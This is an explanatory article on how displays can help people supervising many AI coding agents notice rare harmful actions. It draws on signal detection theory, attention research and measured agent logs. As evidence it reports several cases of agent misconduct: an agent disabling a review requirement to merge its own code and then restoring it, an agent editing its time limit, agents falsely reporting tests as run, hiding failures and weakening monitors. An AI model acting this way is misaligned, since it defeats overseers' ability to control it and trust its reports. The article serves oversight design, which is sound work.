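# Designing displays for people who watch many autonomous AI agents, so that rare anomalies are noticed

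## What a supervisor of AI agents sees, and how detection is measured

A monitoring display for AI agents is a screen on which a person follows many agents at once and picks out the few actions that need a closer look. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, without a person's approval for each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, and many write software. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test. The agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs the test, and repeats these steps until the test passes. A fleet is all the agents that one person or team watches at the same time.

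People watch fleets of agents because they can no longer approve each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats step-by-step approval as impossible once agents execute long chains of actions, and lists monitoring and batch review among the alternatives. The user gives the agent a goal, and the agent's software works out how to pursue it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising agents, calls the difference between what the user requests and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and gives deleted files and altered data as examples of what can go wrong. An anomaly is an action or pattern that departs from what was expected and that a person should examine.

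### What the log holds and what the display shows

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 working sessions from 43 developers using two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They describe the loop that both agents share. The language model reads everything that has happened so far, generates some reasoning, and then either calls a tool (to run a command or read a file, for example) or returns a final answer. If it calls a tool, the software adds the result to the record and the next step begins. A request took an average of 8.8 steps and 10.8 tool calls. Averages are misleading here because sessions varied widely. The median session contained 25 tool calls, but one in a hundred contained more than 1,400.

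By default, both products save a log of each session that includes the user's messages, the text the agent shows the user, every tool call with its exact arguments, every tool result, and a timestamp for each event. An action here means one logged step of the agent, such as a command, a file change or a message. The log also has a place for the model's reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues found that both products encrypt it. A supervisor reading the log can therefore see what the agent did and what it told the user, but not the reasoning that came before. Even readable reasoning needs some caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, as well as agents' reports that concealed failures. Tool calls and tool results are probably the most reliable part of the record.

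Designers have compressed all this into displays in different ways. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents a dashboard that draws each running agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. From each desk, the user can reach a feed of events, a timeline and the raw console. The main view of the dashboard in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) charts the whole population instead of individual agents, showing execution patterns, agents' states and how often people intervene.

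*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents side by side. Each task has a card with a coloured status, the files that the agent has touched, and a one-line summary that a language model writes from the log. The card turns yellow and blinks when the agent has been inactive for too long, has hit an error or has asked a question. It turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. These cues show progress, which suits a developer who wants the work to keep moving. However, an agent that is deleting the wrong thing without hitting an error or asking a question may well keep its blue "running" label, so the developer might notice only if the summary mentions the deletion and they read it.

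### Why nobody can read everything

The obvious alternative to a compressed display is the full log, but coding agents seem to write too fast for a supervisor to read everything. Long and colleagues compare the 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second that coding agents produce with the roughly 5.3 that an adult reads, a six- to ninefold difference. (A token is the unit in which a language model takes in and produces text, roughly three-quarters of an English word.) The two rates come from separate measurements, so the comparison depends on what each one counted.

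The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At three-quarters of a word per token, 238 words a minute is 5.3 tokens a second. The participants read ordinary prose, and people may read shell commands and code more slowly.

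Zhu and colleagues measured output speed by dividing each step's output tokens by the time between the last input and the last piece of output. The median step ran at 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. These figures overstate how fast a supervisor receives readable text. They leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, which was more than half of the time a request took, and they include encrypted reasoning, which the supervisor can't read.

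The totals in the same dataset allow a rough correction to the figure of six to nine times reading speed. The agents produced 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of work on requests, including tool waits, or about 19 tokens a second. Reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output. Claude Code's logs do not report a share, but if it is similar, excluding reasoning leaves about 11 legible tokens a second, which is twice reading speed.

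The supervisor needs to know what the tools returned as well as what the agent wrote, and tool results are long. In the median step, the model generated 214 tokens and took in 875 new ones, most of them presumably tool results. A supervisor would need nearly three minutes to read that step's new input, while the model would need about five seconds to generate its output.

Even on the count most favorable to the reader, one person reading without a break keeps up with about half of one working agent's output. Twenty working agents would produce text about forty times as fast as that person could read it. Reading faster would not close the gap. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues which concluded that people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and 1,000 words a minute is only about 22 tokens a second, a tenth of what the twenty agents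 produce.

The sessions in this dataset spent 92% of their open time waiting for the user, so someone who reads the log during those waits has far more time than the rates above suggest. But a fleet set up to run unattended has few or no such waits.

### Two kinds of signal

People cannot read everything, so the display has to direct their attention to the anomaly. How it can do this depends on where the anomaly is in the record.

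Suppose an agent is asked to correct a typo on a web page and deletes a customer database. The whole anomaly is in one tool call, and anyone who saw that call next to the task description would see the problem. The deletion becomes a spatial signal, an anomaly that a viewer can see at one place on the display because one item looks different, when the display gives it its own colour, shape or position. In a scrolling feed of grey text, it looks like every other command.

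Suppose an agent normally has 2 in every 100 of its file requests refused because it lacks permission to open the files, and this week 4 in 100 are refused. Agents run into locked files all the time, so a reviewer who checked the week's refusals one by one could reasonably pass them all. The doubled rate is a statistical signal, meaning an anomaly that shows only in rates, sequences or correlations and never in a single action. To see it, a person or a program has to count the refusals and compare them with a baseline, the behaviour expected of an agent on that kind of task. The count also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If an agent makes 200 requests a day, the baseline predicts 4 refusals, but chance alone will produce 8 or more on about one day in twenty (assuming that refusals occur independently). In a fleet of twenty such agents, at least one agent's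 rate will seem to have doubled on a typical day when nothing is wrong.

Similarly, the framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at aggregate data over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. Spatial signals mostly call for real-time oversight and statistical signals for systemic oversight, but some statistical signals, such as a burst of refused requests, may need a response within minutes.

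### Hits, false alarms, and the two numbers behind them

A display works if it helps the person using it detect anomalies, and the standard way to measure detection comes from signal detection theory, for which David Green and John Swets wrote the classic textbook in 1966. An observer looks at an item and either flags it or lets it pass. Flagging an anomaly is a hit, letting an anomaly pass is a miss, and flagging a normal item is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of anomalies that the observer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of normal items flagged. For a spatial signal, the item may be one action; for a statistical signal, it is more likely to be an agent's record over an hour or a day.

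H alone is not very informative, since an observer who flags everything scores 100%. It depends both on how well the observer can tell anomalies from normal items and on how readily they flag, which the theory measures separately. Under the theory, each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. This amount follows one bell curve for normal items and another, with a higher average, for anomalies, and the two curves overlap. The observer sets a cutoff and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 the observer has no bias towards or against flagging, and a positive c means that the observer requires more evidence before flagging an item.

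Nobody can inspect the curves directly, but H and F reveal them. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. If the curves have equal width, the geometry gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the sensitivity, and adding them leaves the criterion:

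d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Of two observers watching the same fleet, one might catch 90% of the anomalies and flag 10% of the normal items, while the other catches 70% of the anomalies and flags 2% of the normal items.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Second observer | 70% | 2% | 0.52 | −2.05 | 2.58 | 0.76 |

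The two observers tell anomalies from normal items equally well, but the second needs more evidence before reporting an anomaly. The first therefore looks much better if only hit rates are compared. Out of 100 anomalies, the first misses 10 and the second misses 30. Out of 1,000 normal items, the first sends 100 for an unnecessary check and the second sends 20. Which observer an organisation should prefer depends on how serious a missed anomaly is compared with an unnecessary check.

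The same arithmetic applies when one person tries two displays. If a redesign moves a reviewer from the first row of the table to the second, the drop in false alarms may be welcome, but the reviewer has only become more cautious about flagging and is no better at detecting anomalies. A redesign that held hits at 90% and cut false alarms to 2% would be a real improvement in sensitivity, raising d′ to 3.3. The same distinction applies to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. The extra misses could come from lower sensitivity or a shift in the criterion.

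These measures require knowing which items were anomalies, and people don't always agree on that when judging agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When reviewers disagree about what is risky, the same response can count as a hit under one reviewer's labels and a false alarm under another's, so the measured d′ depends on whose labels are used. Test designers can avoid this problem by planting anomalies that nobody would dispute, but then they test only the clear cases.

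### Which evidence comes from agents

The descriptions of logs and displays above, and the output speeds, are for AI agents, but the reading speed is for people reading prose. Signal detection theory also comes from outside this field, although it has begun to appear here. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the idea of a decision criterion to language models acting as overseers, rather than to people.

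A short search, mostly of preprints, found no experiment that measured how well people detect rare anomalies across a fleet of language-model agents. The nearest work concerns people who supervise one agent's programming. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning. These are miss rates, and without the matching false alarm rate we can't tell whether the developers were unable to distinguish sabotage from ordinary code or were hardly looking for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study that hints at the second explanation. Participants often relied on visible functionality to decide whether to check further, and said that failures brought them back to active evaluation. An anomaly that breaks nothing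 visible would not prompt them in this way.

In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) calls user oversight of multi-agent systems underexplored. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of AI oversight have mostly used artificial verification tasks. ParallelPilot's user study measured completed work and self-reported awareness, but not how accurate people's checking was.

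The detailed evidence on rare targets has to come from older fields: laboratory visual search, luggage screening, radiology and industrial control rooms. There is a reasonable case for borrowing it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are old problems of imperfect automation. The limits of human attention are presumably the same whatever is on the screen. But a luggage screener gets one still image per bag and looks at every bag, whereas an agent's log grows while the supervisor reads it, and the supervisor will never open most of it. Findings about how the eye picks out an odd item should carry over fairly well, but specific miss rates from an airport or a clinic are much less likely to.

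## Deciding what must be noticed, and how soon

The first step in designing a monitoring display is to list the harmful things the agents could do and estimate how soon each harm becomes irreversible. From those estimates, the designer can decide which anomalies a person must see within minutes, which can wait for a review, and which must be blocked because nobody would see them in time.

Suppose one person supervises 50 agents that maintain an online shop's software. Each agent takes 60 actions an hour, a modest pace for a coding agent, so the fleet takes 24,000 actions in an 8-hour shift. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there will be an average of 2.4 harmful actions per shift, although about one shift in eleven will have none (assuming they occur independently). Spending 10 seconds reading each action would take about 67 hours, more than eight people could manage in a shift without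 a break.

### From a list of harms to a response

The list of what must be noticed should start from what the agents can access, not from their instructions. An agent correcting a typo can delete a database only if it has access to that database. How an action looks is also a poor guide to its consequences. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a generated landscape can look boundless and still run in a simulator that somebody can reset, while a short call to a program may affect a live bank.

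For the shop, part of the list might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Where the signal lies | Time before it is hard to undo | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes live customer records | One action | Seconds | Block in advance |
| An agent emails customers a wrong price | One action | None, once the email leaves | Block until a person approves |
| An agent switches off a review requirement and merges its own code | A few actions in one run | Minutes, if merging triggers a release | Block, or watch live |
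| An agent repeats a failing step | One agent's run | Hours, at a growing cost | Live, through an automatic alert |
| An agent reports tests that it never ran | One agent's run | Hours, until somebody relies on the report | Review before release |
| An agent's rate of refused file requests doubles | One agent's record over days | Usually days | Later review |
| A dozen agents copy the same wrong setting | A group of agents | Days, until the next release | Later review |

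The times are guesses for an imaginary shop. A real team would work them out from its backups, its release rules and its agents' permissions.

The second column lists what the display has to put side by side. For the deleted records, showing one action next to the task description is enough. Other failures are visible only across a run. In one real session, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received sixteen empty answers, and then wrote and saved a file of product decisions that the user had never made. Asking questions and saving a file are both ordinary actions, so a supervisor would have had to compare the file with the empty answers to see the problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives further examples of failures that the final output can hide, including infinite loops and available tools that an agent failed to use. In a group of agents,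 the fault may lie between two runs that both look reasonable, as when one agent passes incomplete information to another.

The times in the third column limit what live watching can prevent. A person can prevent a harm only if there is time to notice the action, understand it and stop the agent. If the shop's supervisor looks at each agent in turn for 10 seconds, a full round takes over eight minutes. On average, the supervisor gets to a harmful action about four minutes after it happens, and the agent takes about four more actions in the meantime. An alert can bring the supervisor to the right agent sooner, but not soon enough to stop a deletion that finishes in two seconds.

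In another real session, an agent removed a shared project's requirement for an approving review, merged its own code, and then restored the requirement. The merge triggered an automatic release. Anyone who inspected the project's settings a minute later would have found them in order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws the general lesson that a checkpoint placed after an irreversible release can only document the result. It also warns about agents that continue while a question to a person is pending, because other work may already depend on the action by the time the person refuses. For the short-lived cases in the table, the agent therefore has to wait for the answer.

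### Blocking in advance, and what it costs

A block has to sit where the agent can't change it. In 2024, Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with time limits on its experiments. When experiments ran over, according to Data & Society, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains why such limits belong outside the agent. An agent works out its actions as it goes, so proving that it will never choose a forbidden one may be intractable. It is easier to check a small separate mechanism, such as a permission system or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), that blocks the action whatever the agent decides.

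Blocks are also easier to write for some agents than for others. When an agent calls a program by naming an operation and its arguments, as in "refund order 412, 30 euros", a rule can check both before the operation runs. Zhu and Cai note that this becomes harder when an agent does the same thing by clicking through a screen.

Requiring a person's approval for every irreversible action may create far more requests than anyone can review. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer and counted five kinds of action as irreversible: refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the agent's final declaration that the task is complete. Runs averaged 17 such actions. Failed runs averaged 66 steps, so roughly a quarter of all steps would have needed approval. At that rate, the shop's supervisor would face about 6,200 requests a shift, which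 would take 17 hours at 10 seconds each.

If every irreversible action needed approval, back-office agents would trigger many requests, because their work consists largely of such actions. Coding agents would presumably trigger fewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear down reviewers until they approve by reflex, which can go on for a long time before any visible failure. The category that needs approval should therefore be much narrower than all irreversible actions. For instance, small refunds might go through automatically, while any deletion in the live database would need a person's approval.

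### How often agents misbehave

The shop's rate of one harmful action in 10,000 is an assumption. The best available measurements count sessions rather than actions. The two real sessions described above come from a study of 8,600 coding-agent transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own work. A language model judged each transcript against written definitions of two behaviours. Overstating success means giving the user a materially more favourable account than the evidence in the transcript supports, and evading a monitor means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overstatement and 1.9% contained severe evasion.

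These figures may well be too low, because the researchers worked hardest to avoid false positives among the severe cases, using a second model to argue against each one. The figures also cover only two kinds of misbehaviour. The public dataset, *SWE-chat* (2026), collects logs from open-source developers who chose to install a logging tool, so a fleet that runs unattended inside a company could have higher or lower rates.

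A rate per session can't stand in for a rate per action, since a session contains many actions. SWE-chat contains roughly nine tool calls for every prompt, and a session can contain many prompts. If every action has the same independent chance p of being harmful, a session of n actions contains at least one harmful action with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, a session of 25 actions, the median in the TraceLab logs, has a 0.25% chance of containing a harmful action. For one of the shop's agents, which takes 480 actions in a shift, the chance rises to 4.7% because the agent has more opportunities to cause harm, even though p is the same.

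Converting a rate per session back into a rate per action requires the average session length and the number of bad actions in each bad session. The measured 1.8% would correspond to one action in 10,000 if sessions averaged 180 actions and each bad session contained one bad action. The shop's assumption is therefore plausible, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Harmful actions probably cluster, because an agent that has disabled one check may disable the next. If so, the same number of harmful actions would fall in fewer sessions than the formula predicts.

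This matters for the display because the designer chooses what the supervisor judges. The target is one item in 10,000 if the supervisor judges single actions, but about one in 21 if they judge each agent's whole shift. The low-prevalence effect therefore favours judging whole shifts. But a shift takes much longer to read than an action, and the supervisor can't judge it until it ends, well after the customer records are gone.

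### What happened to live watching in practice

Kitano and co-authors (2026) report a six-week deployment that tested live watching directly. They designed their display for a person following events as they happened, found the stream overwhelming, and moved to reviewing events in batches. They also separated machine faults from agent behaviour. Faults such as a full disk or a dropped connection need a technician and don't indicate what the agent was trying to do, but in a shared feed they can hide the one event that does. The team's experience is good evidence that a live stream can overwhelm the people it was meant for. But they were reporting on their own deployment and ran no user study, so it doesn't show that batched review catches more anomalies.

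Developers who use agents every day combine several methods of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 from the same large company as the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient more than perfect oversight. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky if agents sometimes report tests they never ran.

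### What auditing, live monitoring and steering can each catch

Data & Society compares three practices, using fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. One of them, post-hoc auditing, means reconstructing a run after it has ended. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps.

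An audit of this kind comes too late to prevent anything, and it takes time. Data & Society cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An average adult would need half an hour to read them.

Real-time monitoring can catch a stuck agent, or an early mistake before later steps build on it. One example is a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and a scientist can see at a glance if they don't. But the same graph can look plausible when every label has slipped by one video frame, an error that can occur because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. A good live display catches the faults its designer had in mind, but it can miss others. The example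 is also weaker evidence for live monitoring than it appears, because the laboratory had no built-in monitoring system and its team did not watch agents continuously.

Steering covers what people do before the run starts, such as limiting which folders an agent can open, capping its spending or explaining the method it should follow. It can rule out a failure, but only one that somebody anticipated. Spelling out every detail in advance would also use up the time that delegating was supposed to save.

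Data & Society considers all three practices necessary and asks builders to provide cues and points of intervention that do not require continuous watching. For the shop, steering and blocks would deal with the top rows of the table, auditing with the bottom rows, and live monitoring with the rows in between. The dispute is about who, or what, should do the live monitoring.

### Automated supervisors or human eyes

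Foster argues that one person can't follow hundreds of agents in detail, so the system has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent should stop and ask. Automated supervisors can help, but Foster adds that how a supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system is an open question.

Canale and Soulis tested how well such supervisors work. Five language models each watched recorded runs from the simulated back office, one step at a time. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. The worker agent then continued from that point. Each supervisor intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in 1 to 8 of the 25 that would have succeeded. On the failing runs, the interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points, compared with letting the worker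 continue from the same point with its original action.

That is an impressive result, and automated supervisors don't tire, but the test was easier than monitoring a real fleet would be. Over 70% of the runs were failures. If only 2% were, even the supervisor with the fewest false alarms would probably interrupt more good runs than bad ones. The failures were also honest mistakes that the worker agents weren't trying to hide.

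One of the supervisors, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was much better at diagnosing a failed run afterwards than at preventing the failure. Its corrections raised success by 45 points when it saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, but by only 31 points live. In the live test it tended to step in early and make the worker read another document or order, but the worker could still make the same mistake afterwards. The experiment included no human supervisors, so it doesn't show whether people have the same weakness. The results do suggest that a team should test live supervision separately instead of assuming that a good auditor will also supervise well live.

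Mitchell and colleagues make the case for closer human involvement. They argue that reviewing outputs misses some errors, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. Testing many-step behaviour thoroughly also costs more than most organisations can afford. They conclude that somebody has to assess agents' actions while the agents are running. (Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the Data & Society primer and the interview study, so they are not three independent voices.)

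Checks have to happen during the run, but a program could do many of them. A person is most clearly needed when the decision depends on information outside the log. If an agent proposes to delete 3,000 customer accounts, the shop's supervisor may know that the legal department asked for the deletion that morning, or may be able to call and find out. A second language model reading the same log doesn't have that information. It may also repeat the first model's mistake, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure as one of the drawbacks of combining several agents.

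Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and an agent is not automatically high-risk.

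On this evidence, the shop's supervisor should give live attention only to the few cases that need human judgement within minutes, and software should flag those cases. Everything else that a block doesn't cover can go to batched review.

### Checking the list against what it misses

Any such arrangement depends on the original list of harms, which will be incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many anomalies get through. The result again depends on whether the supervisor samples actions or sessions. Reading 50 random actions gives a 0.5% chance of finding a harmful one at the shop's assumed rate, while reading 50 random sessions gives a 60% chance of finding at least one severe overstatement of success, if the measured 1.8% rate applies. At 25 actions a session and 10 seconds an action, reading those sessions would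 take about three and a half hours, which the shop could spread over a week.

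## How many agents one person can follow

How many agents one person can follow depends on what they have to do with each one. People can remember the state of about three or four things at once, and can watch perhaps nine screens before they start to miss many more events. How many agents they can help depends on how long each one runs before it needs them. These findings come from psychology laboratories, surveillance rooms and research on robots, and may not apply exactly to AI agents. But both numbers are far below the 50 agents in the imaginary shop, so its supervisor will have to rely on the display for most of what they know.

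### What a person can hold in mind

Working memory keeps a small amount of information ready for use over a few seconds. In the standard test of visual working memory, a viewer sees some coloured squares for a fraction of a second. After a short blank, one square reappears, and the viewer reports whether its colour has changed. Most people do well with up to three or four squares, but their accuracy falls as more are added.

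The hit rate H and false alarm rate F from this test give an estimate of how many squares the viewer remembered. Suppose the viewer remembers K of the N squares and answers correctly whenever the test square is one of them. Otherwise the viewer guesses "changed" with probability g. Then:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives K = N(H − F). For example, a viewer who sees eight squares, reports 60% of the changes and wrongly reports a change 20% of the time when nothing changed remembered 8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 3.2 squares.

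Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) drew on many kinds of memory task to argue that people can hold only three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of details remembered as one unit. The older, better-known figure of seven was only a rough estimate. In the National Academies' *Perceptual and Cognitive Constraints* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop for intelligence analysts, the psychologist Edward Awh reported that people remembered three colours on average, with individuals ranging from zero to five. A person's score stayed the same over time and improved little with practice, so an organisation probably can't train supervisors to overcome this limit.

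The limit matters whenever the shop's supervisor looks away. If the supervisor remembers the states of three of the 50 agents and one agent then changes state, there is a 6% chance that it is one of those three. Awh also described an experiment in which a passer-by gave directions to a man dressed as a construction worker. Two other men walked between them carrying a slab of wood, and a different man took the first one's place behind it. Only 30% of the passers-by noticed. A supervisor who returns to an agent after a phone call could easily miss a change that large unless the display marks it.

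An agent is more complicated than a coloured square, so people may be able to follow fewer than three or four. But a developer who knows a project well might remember "the login fix" as a single chunk with many details. In early experiments, people remembered both the colour and the orientation of four objects as well as they remembered four colours alone, but later experiments found that extra features reduced accuracy even when the number of objects stayed the same. Details still seem to be easier to remember when they belong to one object, which is a modest reason to put an agent's task, status and latest message on one card instead of in three panels.

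### Following things that move

A related limit applies when the things being watched move. In an experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), viewers saw ten identical crosses, some of which flashed to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random, and the viewers had to tell a change in a target from a change in another cross. They could do this with up to five targets. In one version, the researchers calculated that a person who attended to the targets one at a time would be right at most 40% of the time. The viewers were right 87% of the time, so they were apparently following several targets at once.

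Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) showed that the number of objects a person can track depends on the objects' speed. Their viewers could track up to eight objects that moved slowly, but only one when the objects moved fast enough. They concluded that people divide a limited resource among the targets, and that fast or crowded targets use more of it.

If a display re-sorts the agents' cards by urgency every few seconds, the supervisor has to keep track of where each card has moved as well as read it. Keeping each agent in a fixed place removes that work. Sorting does put the most urgent case at the top, so a sensible compromise is a fixed grid of agents with a separate list of alerts beside it.

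### Detection as the number of screens grows

Memory and tracking experiments use simple shapes. A wall of surveillance screens is more like a wall of agents, because each screen shows an independent stream of events and most streams are normal. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) summarises an experiment by Tickner and Poulton (1973) in which people watched prison camera feeds for suspicious events. The first two columns below give the experiment's results. The other two show how many events a person would catch and miss if every screen showed one event.

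| Screens | Events detected | Caught, at one event per screen | Missed, at one event per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 84% | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 64% | 10.2 | 5.8 |

Accuracy did not fall when the number of screens increased from four to nine. Increasing it to sixteen raised the number of events caught but quadrupled the number missed. A manager who counted only detections would therefore think sixteen screens worked better, but misses matter more when the actions are rare and harmful.

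Later research supports this but doesn't settle on a number. Stainer and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues in which detection fell as the number of town-centre scenes rose. They also cite interviews with operators of closed-circuit television (CCTV), half of whom felt comfortable watching up to four screens at once. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reviews about 40 publications and reports that most of the literature gives a maximum of 16 images per operator, depending on the complexity of the task. Some guidelines reduce this to nine for scenes with a lot of movement.

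The evidence for the maximum of 16 looks weak. It comes partly from Tickner and Poulton's experiment, in which people watching 16 screens missed more than a third of the events, and partly from how confident operators said they felt. Schreibers and colleagues themselves call the available design guidance disappointing. Control rooms also don't keep to the maximum in practice. In a survey of 11 rooms cited by Stainer and colleagues, the number of cameras per operator ranged from 27 to 520.

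Nine is the better-supported figure, but a designer shouldn't treat it as a safe number of agents. Anyone who looks at the right screen at the right moment has a fair chance of recognising a fight, but a harmful command can look like an ordinary one, and the supervisor may have to open the log and compare it with the task. On the other hand, software that checks every agent's actions and flags some of them may let one person follow more agents. The prison feeds had no such software.

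### Where supervisors look

When a person has more sources than they can watch at once, what they detect depends on how they divide their looks. John Senders developed the earliest mathematical model of this in the 1960s, for people watching dials. His sampling model uses a theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. So a person needs to look every 5 seconds to follow a needle whose fastest back-and-forth swing takes 10 seconds, but only every 50 seconds if that swing takes 100 seconds.

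In Senders's experiments, people looked more often at the faster dials. Compared with the theory, though, they tended to look too rarely at the fast dials and too often at the slow ones.

A harmful action may leave an agent's status card unchanged. The sampling model would treat a card that stays on "running" for an hour as a very slow dial, which the supervisor hardly needs to look at. That would be right if the card showed everything that mattered.

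Christopher Wickens and colleagues later used studies of pilots to build a broader model called SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. People look more often at a blinking card because it is salient, and less often at a log that takes three clicks to open because of the effort. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new at a source, and value is how much it matters if they miss it.

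The model implies that an agent that rarely misbehaves will get few looks, even if its mistakes would be costly. Suppose that 49 of the shop's agents each run into an ordinary problem once an hour, and that missing one costs 1 unit. The fiftieth agent can change live customer records. It does something harmful once in 1,000 hours, at a cost of 100 units. As a simplification, let the supervisor ignore salience and effort and divide their looks in proportion to expectancy times value:

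- each ordinary agent: 1 × 1 = 1
- the agent with access to customer records: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

The fiftieth agent, the dangerous one, then gets 0.1 of every 49.1 looks, or about 0.2%. If each look takes 10 seconds, the supervisor checks each ordinary agent about every 8 minutes and the dangerous one every 82 minutes, for a total of about one minute in an 8-hour shift. The dangerous agent would get as many looks as the others only if its mistakes did 1,000 units of harm.

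This supervisor isn't being careless, since looks at the other agents pay off far more often. In practice the neglect may well be worse, because people learn what to expect partly from experience, and a supervisor who has never seen this agent misbehave may expect nothing at all. (The low-prevalence effect comes on top of this, because it applies even when the supervisor does look.)

Eye-tracking in a real control room fits this account. Stainer and colleagues tracked the eye movements of two police CCTV operators in Dundee, each for 15 minutes in a morning, an afternoon and a night shift. The operators had a wall of 47 monitors fed by about 100 cameras, and each had a spot monitor, a personal screen that showed one chosen camera at a time. Both spent over 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor in every session, and one never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions.

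The two operators' choice of cameras also changed with the time of day. They watched nightclubs closely at night and very little in mid-morning. The researchers suggest that the operators chose scenes where they expected crime. Two operators are too few to generalise from, and the study didn't measure what they missed. But if agent supervisors behave similarly, they will spend most of their time in one agent's log and rarely look at the overview. The overview therefore has to show what happened while the supervisor was looking elsewhere, as well as what is happening now.

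Choosing where to look may also be the main skill. Stainer and colleagues cite research in which untrained people predicted violence from a single video as well as trained operators did. Any advantage operators have would then lie in knowing which camera to select. Similarly, a new supervisor of AI agents may need more training in which agents can do damage, and when, than in how to read a log.

### How many agents one person can serve

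Research on robots approaches the question through the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) used two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to get it back on track. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to serve NT/IT others. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can serve:

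FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its supervisor's time, perhaps for an answer or a correction. The fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5, because five agents that need 3 minutes each take up all of the supervisor's time in each 15-minute cycle.

Crandall and colleagues (2005) extended this reasoning to teams of different kinds of robots. Such a team works only if each robot can run alone for at least as long as the operator needs to serve all the others. An agent that can run alone for only 5 minutes can't share a supervisor with four agents that need 3 minutes each, because serving those four would leave it unattended for 12 minutes.

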